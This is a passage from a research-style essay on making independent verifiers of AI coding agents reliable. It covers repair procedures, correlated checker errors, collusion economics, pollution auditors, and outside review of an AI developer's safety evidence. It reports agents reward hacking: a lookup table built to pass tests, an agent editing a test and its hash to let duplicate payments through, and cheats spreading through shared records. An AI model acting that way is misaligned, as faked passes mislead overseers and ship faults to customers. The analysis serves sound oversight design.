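In the same project, Feng and colleagues describe a metadata repair in unusual detail. They wanted to know how predictable the later requirements in each task were, so they had three coding agents label 147 groups of requirements, in batches of 49. For each group, the agent was supposed to read only the information available before the request, predict what the user might ask for next, and then see the actual request.

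An indexing error spoiled nine items in the second batch by including the actual request in the first reading. Reviewing the predictions could not have fixed this, because even a plausible one was worthless if the agent had seen the request. The researchers corrected the program, and a fresh annotator made nine new predictions without seeing the requests. They also checked all 49 corrected packets in the batch, including those with no known fault.

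One of the researchers reviewed all 147 items. A second, model-assisted review, done without knowledge of how the tested agents had performed, confirmed 134 and logged 13 changes. Three changed the meaning of a label, one fixed a punctuation mark in the data format, and nine corrected the provenance of the replaced predictions. A reviewer checking only whether the labels were right would have had no reason to make those nine changes.

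All nine came from a single incident, so they are not evidence that provenance is generally more error-prone than labels. But they show that repairing a value changes where it came from, so somebody has to update the provenance too.

### Should a verifier repair what it finds?

The duty matrix keeps repair and verification apart, but combining them has practical advantages. A verifier that has found a fault already has an input that triggers it and has often read the relevant code. Sending the work back takes another round, and the producer may not understand the report.

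Feng and colleagues provide some evidence of this drawback. They gave twelve models programming tasks in stages. When a model failed a stage, they described up to two problems at a time in ordinary language and kept the tests hidden. Models fully corrected only 15.4% of the failed stages within two further attempts. A verifier with access to the failing test might have done better, although the researchers did not try this, and some stages may simply have been hard.

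Sion and April take the opposite position with their rule "verify, do not repair". Their verifier sends the producer a minimal counterexample with the input or sequence of requests, what the program did and which guarantee it violated. It does not send the test or suggest a fix. The producer repairs the program, and the verifier reruns all the evidence it had committed to in advance, including the tests that passed before. After a set number of rounds, it reports any guarantee that still fails as violated.

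A verifier that writes a fix becomes a second producer with an interest in the fix passing. Its fix and its test may also share the same misunderstanding, as with the $100 discount, and no independent party is left to notice. Withholding the tests is meant to prevent a different problem, in which the producer writes a program that does little more than pass them.

The results from Feng and colleagues also support this side. Of the individual repairs that succeeded, 20.9% still left another stated requirement unmet. When the researchers rechecked requirements at a later stage, 11.4% of those that had previously worked failed. Whoever makes a repair, somebody has to recheck more than the part that was broken, and the repairer is poorly placed to look for damage the fix caused.

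The objection is weaker when a check leaves no room for judgement. If a fixed program decides whether a file opens or a robot's task can be completed, it makes little difference who wrote the repair. Jiang and colleagues use such programs where they can, and a model's approval cannot override a failure that a program reports. But other checks in their system depend on the judgement of GPT-5.5-Pro, which also helped to write the items. Repeating such a check after a repair gives less protection, because whatever led the model to write the repair may also lead it to approve it.

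The rule of Sion and April is the better default for agents. The argument from speed is strongest in an office where only the person who found a fault understands it. With agents, a company can let the verifier write an urgent fix, treat that verifier as the fix's producer, and have another verifier that had no part in the fix check it. This exception should not extend to expected values, because a second verifier using the new value would get the same meaningless pass as the first.

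### A repair procedure

For the payment service, these rules lead to a procedure with four steps.

1. **Keep the original.** The repairer adds the proposed value as a new entry and leaves the old value and the failed result in place.
2. **State the reason.** The proposal explains which value is wrong, what evidence shows this and where the new value came from. "The manifest is out of date" is only a guess until somebody identifies the approved change that made it so.
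3. **Get separate approval.** Someone who neither produced the artifact nor proposed the repair examines the evidence and approves the exact new value. If no change was approved, the old value stands.
4. **Verify afresh.** A verifier that made none of the changes reruns the failed check and everything that depends on the value, starting from the artifact itself and not from saved results.

Routine normalization does not need a person's approval each time, provided that somebody has approved the conversion program and the original remains available. Every correction to an expected value does need a person's approval, which is practical only if there are few corrections. A company with hundreds a week should first find out why its manifest keeps going out of date, because an approver who sees that many will soon stop reading them.

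Under this procedure, the second agent still notices the mismatch, but it can only file a proposal containing the old hash, the new hash and the names of the three edited tests. The agent searches for an approved change that would explain the edits and finds none, so it writes that down and passes the proposal to the test owner.

Suppose the test owner reads the three edits and finds that two follow from a recent change to the company's refund rules. The third test used to require the service to reject a duplicate payment, and the first agent changed it to let the service accept one. The test owner approves the other two edits and restores the third test. A program computes the hash of the approved suite, the release manager accepts it, and the manifest gains a new line below the old one.

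The test runner then runs all 240 tests on the current code. The duplicate-payment test fails, as it should have originally. The first agent receives a counterexample, two identical payments that both went through, and fixes the code. This time it cannot change the test. The runner repeats the suite, all 240 tests pass, and the suite's hash matches a value that neither agent wrote.

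## Choosing a checker that does not share the producer's blind spots

The payment company's release now depends on 240 tests that its agents cannot edit. Those tests may still miss faults, and every new feature needs more tests. The quickest option is to ask the agent that wrote the code to write them. The company could also ask the same model in a new session, a model from another provider, or an engineer.

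### Three ways a producer's own tests mislead

An agent can aim to pass the tests rather than meet the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a specification and a set of visible tests, and held back a second set that tested the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests tried each kind of query separately, while the hidden tests combined several kinds in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. On tasks whose reference program had more than 25,000 lines, the gap between the two pass rates reached 100 percentage points in the worst case. Instead of writing a working compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

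The researchers count every such gap as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure. Some gaps may instead come from failed attempts to make the features work together, since weaker models had larger gaps. In both cases, the visible tests made the programs look better than they were, so the payment company should keep some of its tests where the first agent cannot read them.

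The code and the tests can also share a misreading, as with the $100 discount. The risk grows if the test writer reads the code first, because it may take a fault for the intended behaviour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a model that read a faulty text-comparison function and then wrote a test requiring its incorrect result. A checker can avoid copying the code's faults by writing its tests from the specification before it sees the code, although it may still misread the specification.

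Even an agent that understands the task may test only what it thought of. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. They ran each suite on an average of 74 deliberately faulty versions of the application, each breaking one requirement. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of these versions. Yet the programs it wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests, so it was much better at building the software than at testing it.

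In one case, a command had to accept several file paths, but the faulty version ignored the second. Claude's test caught the fault because it supplied two paths, while GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one and missed it. These agents wrote their tests without seeing any code, so separating the checker from the producer does not prevent such misses. More reasoning effort helps somewhat. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31.3% at its low reasoning setting to 46.5% at very high, at about five times the cost.

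### Testing a fresh context and a different model

Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier catches more faults than the producer's own tests, and whether a verifier from another provider catches even more. They registered both hypotheses and the analysis plan before the main runs.

They used three small services with ten requirements each. They wrote the first, for documents and payments, and had two other AI models write the services for room booking and equipment loans. The services had 46 seeded faults between them. Each was a small deliberate error that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden suite. The experiment ran as follows:

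1. The producer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, and could revise both for up to five rounds.
2. A verifier in a fresh context, which had seen none of the producer's conversation or tests, wrote tests from the specification alone. The researchers then froze these tests.
3. The verifier read the program and added tests. It also received up to six slightly altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to catch, and could add tests to catch them.
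4. The researchers ran every set of tests on the seeded faults, leaving out tests that failed on a correct reference program.

They ran each service five times. For comparison, they also tried verifiers that did only step 2 or only step 3, and one that did both but ran on GPT-5.5.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All faults | Extra tokens per run |
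|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The producer | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | none |
| Same model, from the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 67,400 |
| Same model, with the program in view | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 76,400 |
| Same model, specification first, then program | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 125,900 |
| Other provider's model, specification first, then program | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 69,800 |

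For each fault, Sion and April compared how often two sets of tests caught it over the five runs. The full same-model verifier did better than the producer on 11 faults and worse on 1, and they tied on the other 34. If neither were really better, each of the 12 untied faults would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006

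The verifier from the other provider did worse than the full same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none (p = 0.0005).

The benefit of a fresh context varied between services. On equipment loans, the producer and all three same-model verifiers caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time. On documents and payments, a fresh context helped catch more faults, including some in idempotency keys, the codes that let a service recognise a repeated payment request and charge only once. The producer's program correctly tied each key to a user, but its tests never checked this. One seeded fault tied the key to a login session instead, and another did the same with the markers that track a user's place in a long list. The producer's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the full same-model verifier caught them 6 times out of 10.

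Verifiers that wrote tests from the specification also found gaps in it. They reported at least one open question in 91% of runs, such as whether an empty idempotency key is valid. An engineer can answer these questions before the code depends on a guess.

Some of the improvement may come from extra effort rather than the fresh context. The full verifier used about 126,000 more tokens and got feedback from altered programs, while the producer had no equivalent second attempt. A fairer comparison would give the producer the same budget and feedback in its original conversation.

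### The producer's right to contest

Independent tests can also be wrong. If Sion and April had blocked every program that failed any of the full same-model verifier's tests, they would have stopped a correct program in 14 of 15 runs.

Most of those failures came from the researchers' own test harness. Some tests are meant to run several times with different inputs, but the harness ran them with no inputs, so they crashed on every program. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests the researchers had counted as invalid. When they ran these tests properly, the number of blocked programs fell to 8, and when they left out every invalid test, it fell to 2. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were themselves wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release.

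A producer exposed the defect by disputing the test failures. It reported that the verifier's tests "were called without their arguments" and left its program unchanged. A more compliant agent might have altered a correct program until the broken tests passed.

A producer should therefore be able to contest evidence but not edit it. At the payment company, the first agent could attach an objection to a failed test, naming the error or the requirement the test contradicts. The failure would stay on record and the release would stay blocked until the test owner decided. An agent under pressure to finish has a reason to make weak objections, so the test owner should check each one against the specification or by running the test on a version known to handle the case correctly. The test runner can prevent many disputes by reporting "could not run" separately from "failed".

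Public descriptions of agents rarely mention independent validation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers, technical documents and similar sources. Independent validation was clearly visible in 4 of them, and a way for users or other affected people to challenge an agent's action in only 1. Companies may have controls they do not publish.

### When the producer really makes mistakes

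The producer's final programs in Sion and April's experiment were all correct, so the researchers could count correct programs that the tests blocked, but not faulty ones that the tests let through.

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents left real defects in their copies of websites. One agent builds a working copy of a real website and checks it. A verifier in a separate context then examines a frozen version that it cannot edit. In 229 matched pairs of builder and verifier reports from past runs, the builder had passed its own work in 219, and the verifier failed 139 of those.

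This does not mean that 139 copies were defective, because in many pairs the agents may have examined different versions, checked different things or had different access to the original site. Xie and colleagues found concrete evidence of a defect in 39 of the 219 pairs (18%). They could confirm in only one pair that both agents had made the same check on the same version. The builder in that pair had reported no broken images on 25 pages, but the verifier found some on three archive pages.

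The 39 pairs are good evidence that an agent's checks can pass work with real defects, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens. Both agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding these defects did not generally require a model from a second provider. The verifier accounted for about a third of the recorded model costs.

### Why one pair of models cannot settle the question

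Sion and April's second result comes from only one model per provider, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5 was a worse verifier because it differed from the producer or because it was less capable. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at testing these services, or less thorough, since it used little more than half as many tokens as the Claude verifier.

A fairer test would have each model check both its own work and the other's. Suppose the results were:

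| | Model 1 checks | Model 2 checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Faults in model 1's programs** | 80% caught | 75% caught |
| **Faults in model 2's programs** | 90% caught | 65% caught |

Across both rows, the models catch an average of 82.5% of each other's faults and 72.5% of their own. Each model appears once as a checker in each average, so a general difference in skill cancels out, and the 10-point difference is the benefit of using a different model. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the different model was worse.

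Sion and April have only the first row. They also seeded the faults, so the experiment could not show whether a verifier overlooks the kinds of mistakes its own model tends to make. That risk is the main reason for using a different model as the verifier.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found some support for mixing models. Song tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors, all written by a model identified in Song's logs as Claude Opus 4.6. One review by the same model in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh same-model reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair may have done better just because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be chance.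 Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third provider, did no better than same-model review.

Song also found no clear advantage for a fresh session over a review in the original conversation. The reviewers in that experiment mostly read the material and listed problems, whereas Sion and April's verifiers wrote tests that a program ran. A fresh session may help more with writing tests.

One weakness in Song's data is that the agent session that ran the same-model reviews also transcribed them into files, without keeping the raw output. In one run, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that they came from real reviews and excluded the run. Language may also have lowered the same-model reviews' score in the main comparison, because Song's scoring program looked for matches with Korean text and 20 of the 30 same-model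 reviews in the first run were in English.

### What shared blind spots cost

Doubts about whether people working separately make independent mistakes go back to a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

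Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents from several vendors. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs, from different vendors and in different programming languages, made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

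A majority vote among three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. A vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

The same problem affects checkers, and its cost can be calculated. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of faults that two checkers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The share that both miss is

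*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent checkers would have. The second term adds the overlap due to shared blind spots, and follows from the definition of correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for two models that accept the same false claim.

If each checker misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss

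0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, 40 out of 1,000 faults would get past both. That number would rise to 120 if the second checker missed 60% of the faults that the first one missed, even if it still missed only 20% of faults overall.

The formula also shows when a different checker is worth having:

| First checker misses | Second checker misses | Correlation | Both miss |
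|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.25 | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.2 | 12% |

Halving the correlation helps exactly as much here as halving the errors the second checker misses on its own. In the last row, the second checker is much more independent but also much weaker, and the pair does no better than two good checkers with a correlation of 0.5.

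### How strongly models' errors correlate

Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations for 15 open-weight models that judged fixed true and false statements. One method of reading the models' internal signals gave an average correlation of 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for two of different families. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share was slightly higher for models of different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for models of the same family. Changing the family reduced the correlation, but differences in accuracy between pairs of models mattered at least as much.

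*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of three providers' models. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a plausible value for planning, but neither study measured missed software faults.

The closest evidence on software comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. When five programs voted, groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs that a producer is likely to forget, such as the largest permitted value.

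Using a better model as the checker may not remove shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Adding more models to a vote is not a reliable remedy either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted the correct answer.

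A company should investigate a disagreement between checkers rather than settle it by majority vote. If one checker finds an input that makes the code charge a customer twice, the code has a bug even if every other checker approved it.

### Models that favour their own output

A model that grades work, rather than writing tests for a program to run, may also be biased towards its own output. This bias is difficult to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for mixing bias with deserved high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate them by comparing a model's score for its own answer with a reference judgement of the answer's quality.

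Models differ widely in how they rate their own answers. In one test in *UDA* (2025), some overrated their own answers relative to other judges by as much as 90%, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own work in programming tasks when given a detailed marking scheme, and that the bias was stronger when they recognised the work as their own. Hiding the author's name is only a partial remedy, because a model may recognise its own style.

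This bias can have more effect when the verifier reads a change and judges whether it is good enough, so a different model or a person is more valuable there. It can have less effect when the verifier must write its tests before seeing the program and a test runner decides whether the program passes.

For the payment service, the sensible starting point is a verifier that runs in a fresh context and writes tests from the specification before it reads the code. The first agent should not configure or instruct the verifier, but both can run on the same model. The company could add a second provider's model where a missed fault would do the most harm, such as in handling duplicate payments, once tests on known faults show that it finds them about as well as the first model. An engineer should still settle the questions that the specification leaves open, because two models may resolve an ambiguity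 in the same wrong way.

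## Who appoints, configures and rewards the checker

The payment company's verifier now runs in a fresh context and writes its tests before it reads the code. But the first agent would still control the check if it decided when to launch the verifier, wrote the verifier's instructions and forwarded the result to the release manager, even if the two agents had different roles and accounts.

If the verifier catches a certain fault 80% of the time, a single run misses it 20% of the time. An agent that can run the verifier five times and forward whichever result it likes will have at least one pass to forward with a probability of

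1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

if the runs are independent. The agent needn't be dishonest to do this, since anyone who takes a failure for a fluke will try again. It could also weaken the check by leaving a requirement out of the instructions, setting a small token budget or stopping a run that seems slow.

### Managerial and incentive independence

Standards for critical software dealt with this problem long before coding agents existed. IEEE Standard 1012, on verifying software, distinguishes three kinds of independence from the developers: technical, managerial and financial. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more independence for more critical software.

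Sion and April adapt the IEEE distinction between technical, managerial and financial independence to agents. Technical independence concerns the verifier's context and model. Managerial independence means the producer's process cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with incentive independence, which means the verifier gains nothing from a pass. If a company rewards its verifier for successful releases, the verifier has the same incentive as the producer.

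The payment company could achieve managerial independence by having the security team's scheduler start the verifier on every proposed change. Only the security team would be able to edit the verifier's stored instructions and budget. The company would record every run, and a failure would block the release even if a later run passed.

Somebody also has to decide what the verifier must demonstrate. Sion and April put this in a "Verification Contract", which lists guarantees for each requirement and the evidence needed to support each guarantee. One guarantee is that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. An agent may draft the contract, but a human approves it before any code exists, so the producer can't adjust the guarantees to suit its program. The final report also lists what the verifier could not test, such as simultaneous retries on several servers.

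Incentive independence is harder to confirm. An auditor can read the verifier's instructions and object to a line such as "help us release by Friday". But training also shapes what the verifier tries to achieve, and the company may know little about how the model provider trained it.

Sion and April varied the verifier's context and model but not who controlled it, so their experiment provides no evidence on either kind of independence. Economists have studied such independence in people.

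### When colluding pays

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models a principal who owns a business, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who reports on it. The agent knows whether conditions are easy or hard. If they are easy and the principal doesn't know, the agent can do less work and claim they were hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions, and can hide it but not forge it. The agent may therefore offer the supervisor a share of the gain to hide the proof.

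In Tirole's solution, the principal pays the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay to suppress it. This costs the principal more than employing a supervisor who would never take a bribe, but it removes the reason to collude.

In *Effect of separation of duties on firm costs and employee incentives*, Jones (1996) models separation of duties as a problem between a firm and its employees. One employee instigates the fraud and bears all the costs of arranging the collusion. The others compare their share of the proceeds with the penalties they would face if caught. Anyone who refuses must also decide whether to report the offer, which carries its own risk of censure.

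A simple condition combines the two models. Let *B* be what the parties gain from a pass that the work does not deserve, *R* the checker's reward for reporting the fault, *k* the cost of arranging the collusion, *q* the chance of discovery and *F* the total penalties. If the parties care only about the average outcome, colluding pays when

B > R + k + qF

Suppose *R* is $1,000, *k* is $500, *q* is 20% and *F* is $30,000. The right-hand side is then $7,500, so a fraud worth $10,000 pays. If the company checks more often and raises the chance of discovery to 30%, the right-hand side becomes $10,500 and the same fraud no longer pays.

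Making collusion more expensive can backfire when the thieves choose how much to steal. If *k* rises from $500 to $2,000 and *q* stays at 20%, a fraud must bring in more than $9,000 to be worthwhile. Jones found that separating duties may therefore only increase the amount stolen. In Jones's model, the probability of collusion also rose with its cost, which the simple condition does not explain.

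AI agents receive no wages, so only some of this carries over to them:

| Term | Among employees | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| *B*, gain from a false pass | Money, or less work | A pass, if instructions or training reward passing |
| *R*, reward for reporting | A bonus | Instructions or training that reward finding real faults |
| *k*, cost of colluding | Secret talks with a colleague who may report them | Close to zero if the agents share notes |
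| *q*, chance of discovery | Audits | Repeated checks and a second record |
| *F*, penalties | Dismissal or prosecution | Nothing comparable for the agent itself |

Tirole assumes that the supervisor cannot forge proof, which is doubtful for AI agents. A verifier that gains from reporting faults might invent them, so its reward should depend on a counterexample that somebody else can reproduce. Jones also concluded that a firm that must hire extra employees to separate duties will more likely than not lose money by doing so. That finding matters less for AI agents, because adding a second one means paying for tokens instead of a salary.

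The full condition still applies to the people in charge of the agents. If a company ties a manager's bonus to release dates and lets the same manager configure the verifier, that manager has both a reason to want a false pass and the means to get one.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters who appoints and pays a checker comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit with pollution readings from three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

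Under the system's rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificates over false reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, some auditors were probably reporting readings they had not taken.

The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

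- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

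Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for airborne particles show how the auditors had been reporting:

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

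Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the backchecks found that 59% did. A reading just under the limit makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

Across all pollutants, auditors working for the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

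The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant had no say in their appointment or pay. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found similar effects when they compared each firm with itself. The results are therefore not explained by better auditors being more willing to join the new system.

The experiment tested the four parts only as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay would not stop a plant from offering a bribe. Backchecks would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements. Separate, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments had some effect of their own.

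An agent pipeline can copy all four parts. The payment company's security team could choose the verifier, pay for the verifier's tokens from the team's own budget, have someone else repeat a random fifth of the checks, and keep or replace verifiers based on how well their results agree with the repeated checks. The budget has to cover thorough testing. If a coding agent could cap the verifier's tokens far below what that requires, the verifier would be in much the same position as the underpaid auditors.

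The Gujarat results concern people who depended on fees, so the 80% figure is not evidence of how a model would behave. They apply more directly to companies that sell verification tools. If development teams choose and pay for their own verifier, a vendor whose product fails too many releases will lose customers to a more lenient one.

### How cheating spreads without a deal

The economic models assume that collusion requires an agreement. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models, Vaid (2026) found that agents can join in cheating without an agreement.

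Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

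When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' code, which labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents sometimes cheated without a teammate's example. When Vaid gave single agents an empty record and one sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

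Vaid also tested ways to stop the cheating from spreading. These results are for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| Measure | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| An honest agent's note in the shared record | 96% | 93% |
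| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with no label on the cheat | 64% | 21% |
| Two such warnings, with no label on the cheat | 76% | 2.5% |

Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when there was no label.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop later agents from cheating either. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may learn the method from the record, since even a rejected cheat contains code that passes the faulty test. The results fit both explanations, because labelling a cheat as accepted or rejected made a large difference, but many agents still copied rejected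 cheats.

In a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without any labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the experiments that changed only the record point in the same direction. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

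These rates do not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. How models rank may depend on the set-up, because Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks had a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

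The experiments mainly concern producers. The one AI reviewer did its job well, so there is no direct evidence that a verifier becomes lenient by sharing a workspace with agents that cheat. The risk is still plausible for a verifier that writes code, because its work is similar to that of the agents Vaid tested and it could treat an earlier acceptance as approval of a shortcut. Keeping the verifier out of the producers' chat and record of accepted work has little downside, because it needs only the specification and a frozen copy of the program.

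What the verifier releases into the workspace also matters. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and ensuring that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. Nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops agents from copying them.

At the payment company, the second agent's edit to the manifest turned a failure into a pass, and any agent that reads the repository's history can see that the edit worked. The company has to keep that history for auditors but can move the record of failed and reversed changes to storage that its working agents cannot read. It should also start each new task in a fresh context. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's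 notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had seen no cheat.

### Who checks an AI developer's safety evidence

AI developers have the payment company's problem on a larger scale. A developer trains a model, designs and runs the safety tests, and reports the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it rates the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

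The report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is about Claude models. Such a review may find errors in the argument, but it does not meet the definition of managerial independence, because Anthropic trains and runs the reviewer.

Anthropic also shows its reports to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

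The reviewers had the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the public version would therefore have viewed the monitoring too favourably, even if every sentence in that version was true. A company can have good reasons to withhold an example, such as confidentiality, but the omission still affects the reader's judgement.

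Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal report, so they could not check whether Anthropic had left other examples out of that version too. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording after its feedback but none of their conclusions.

An earlier review shows why a checker needs evidence of its own. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. The evidence included a staff survey, and Anthropic's summary of it had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR published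 both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original, so the correction did not hide the mistake.

METR had much wider access for its next assessment, but the public saw little of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could tell where they had to take its word.

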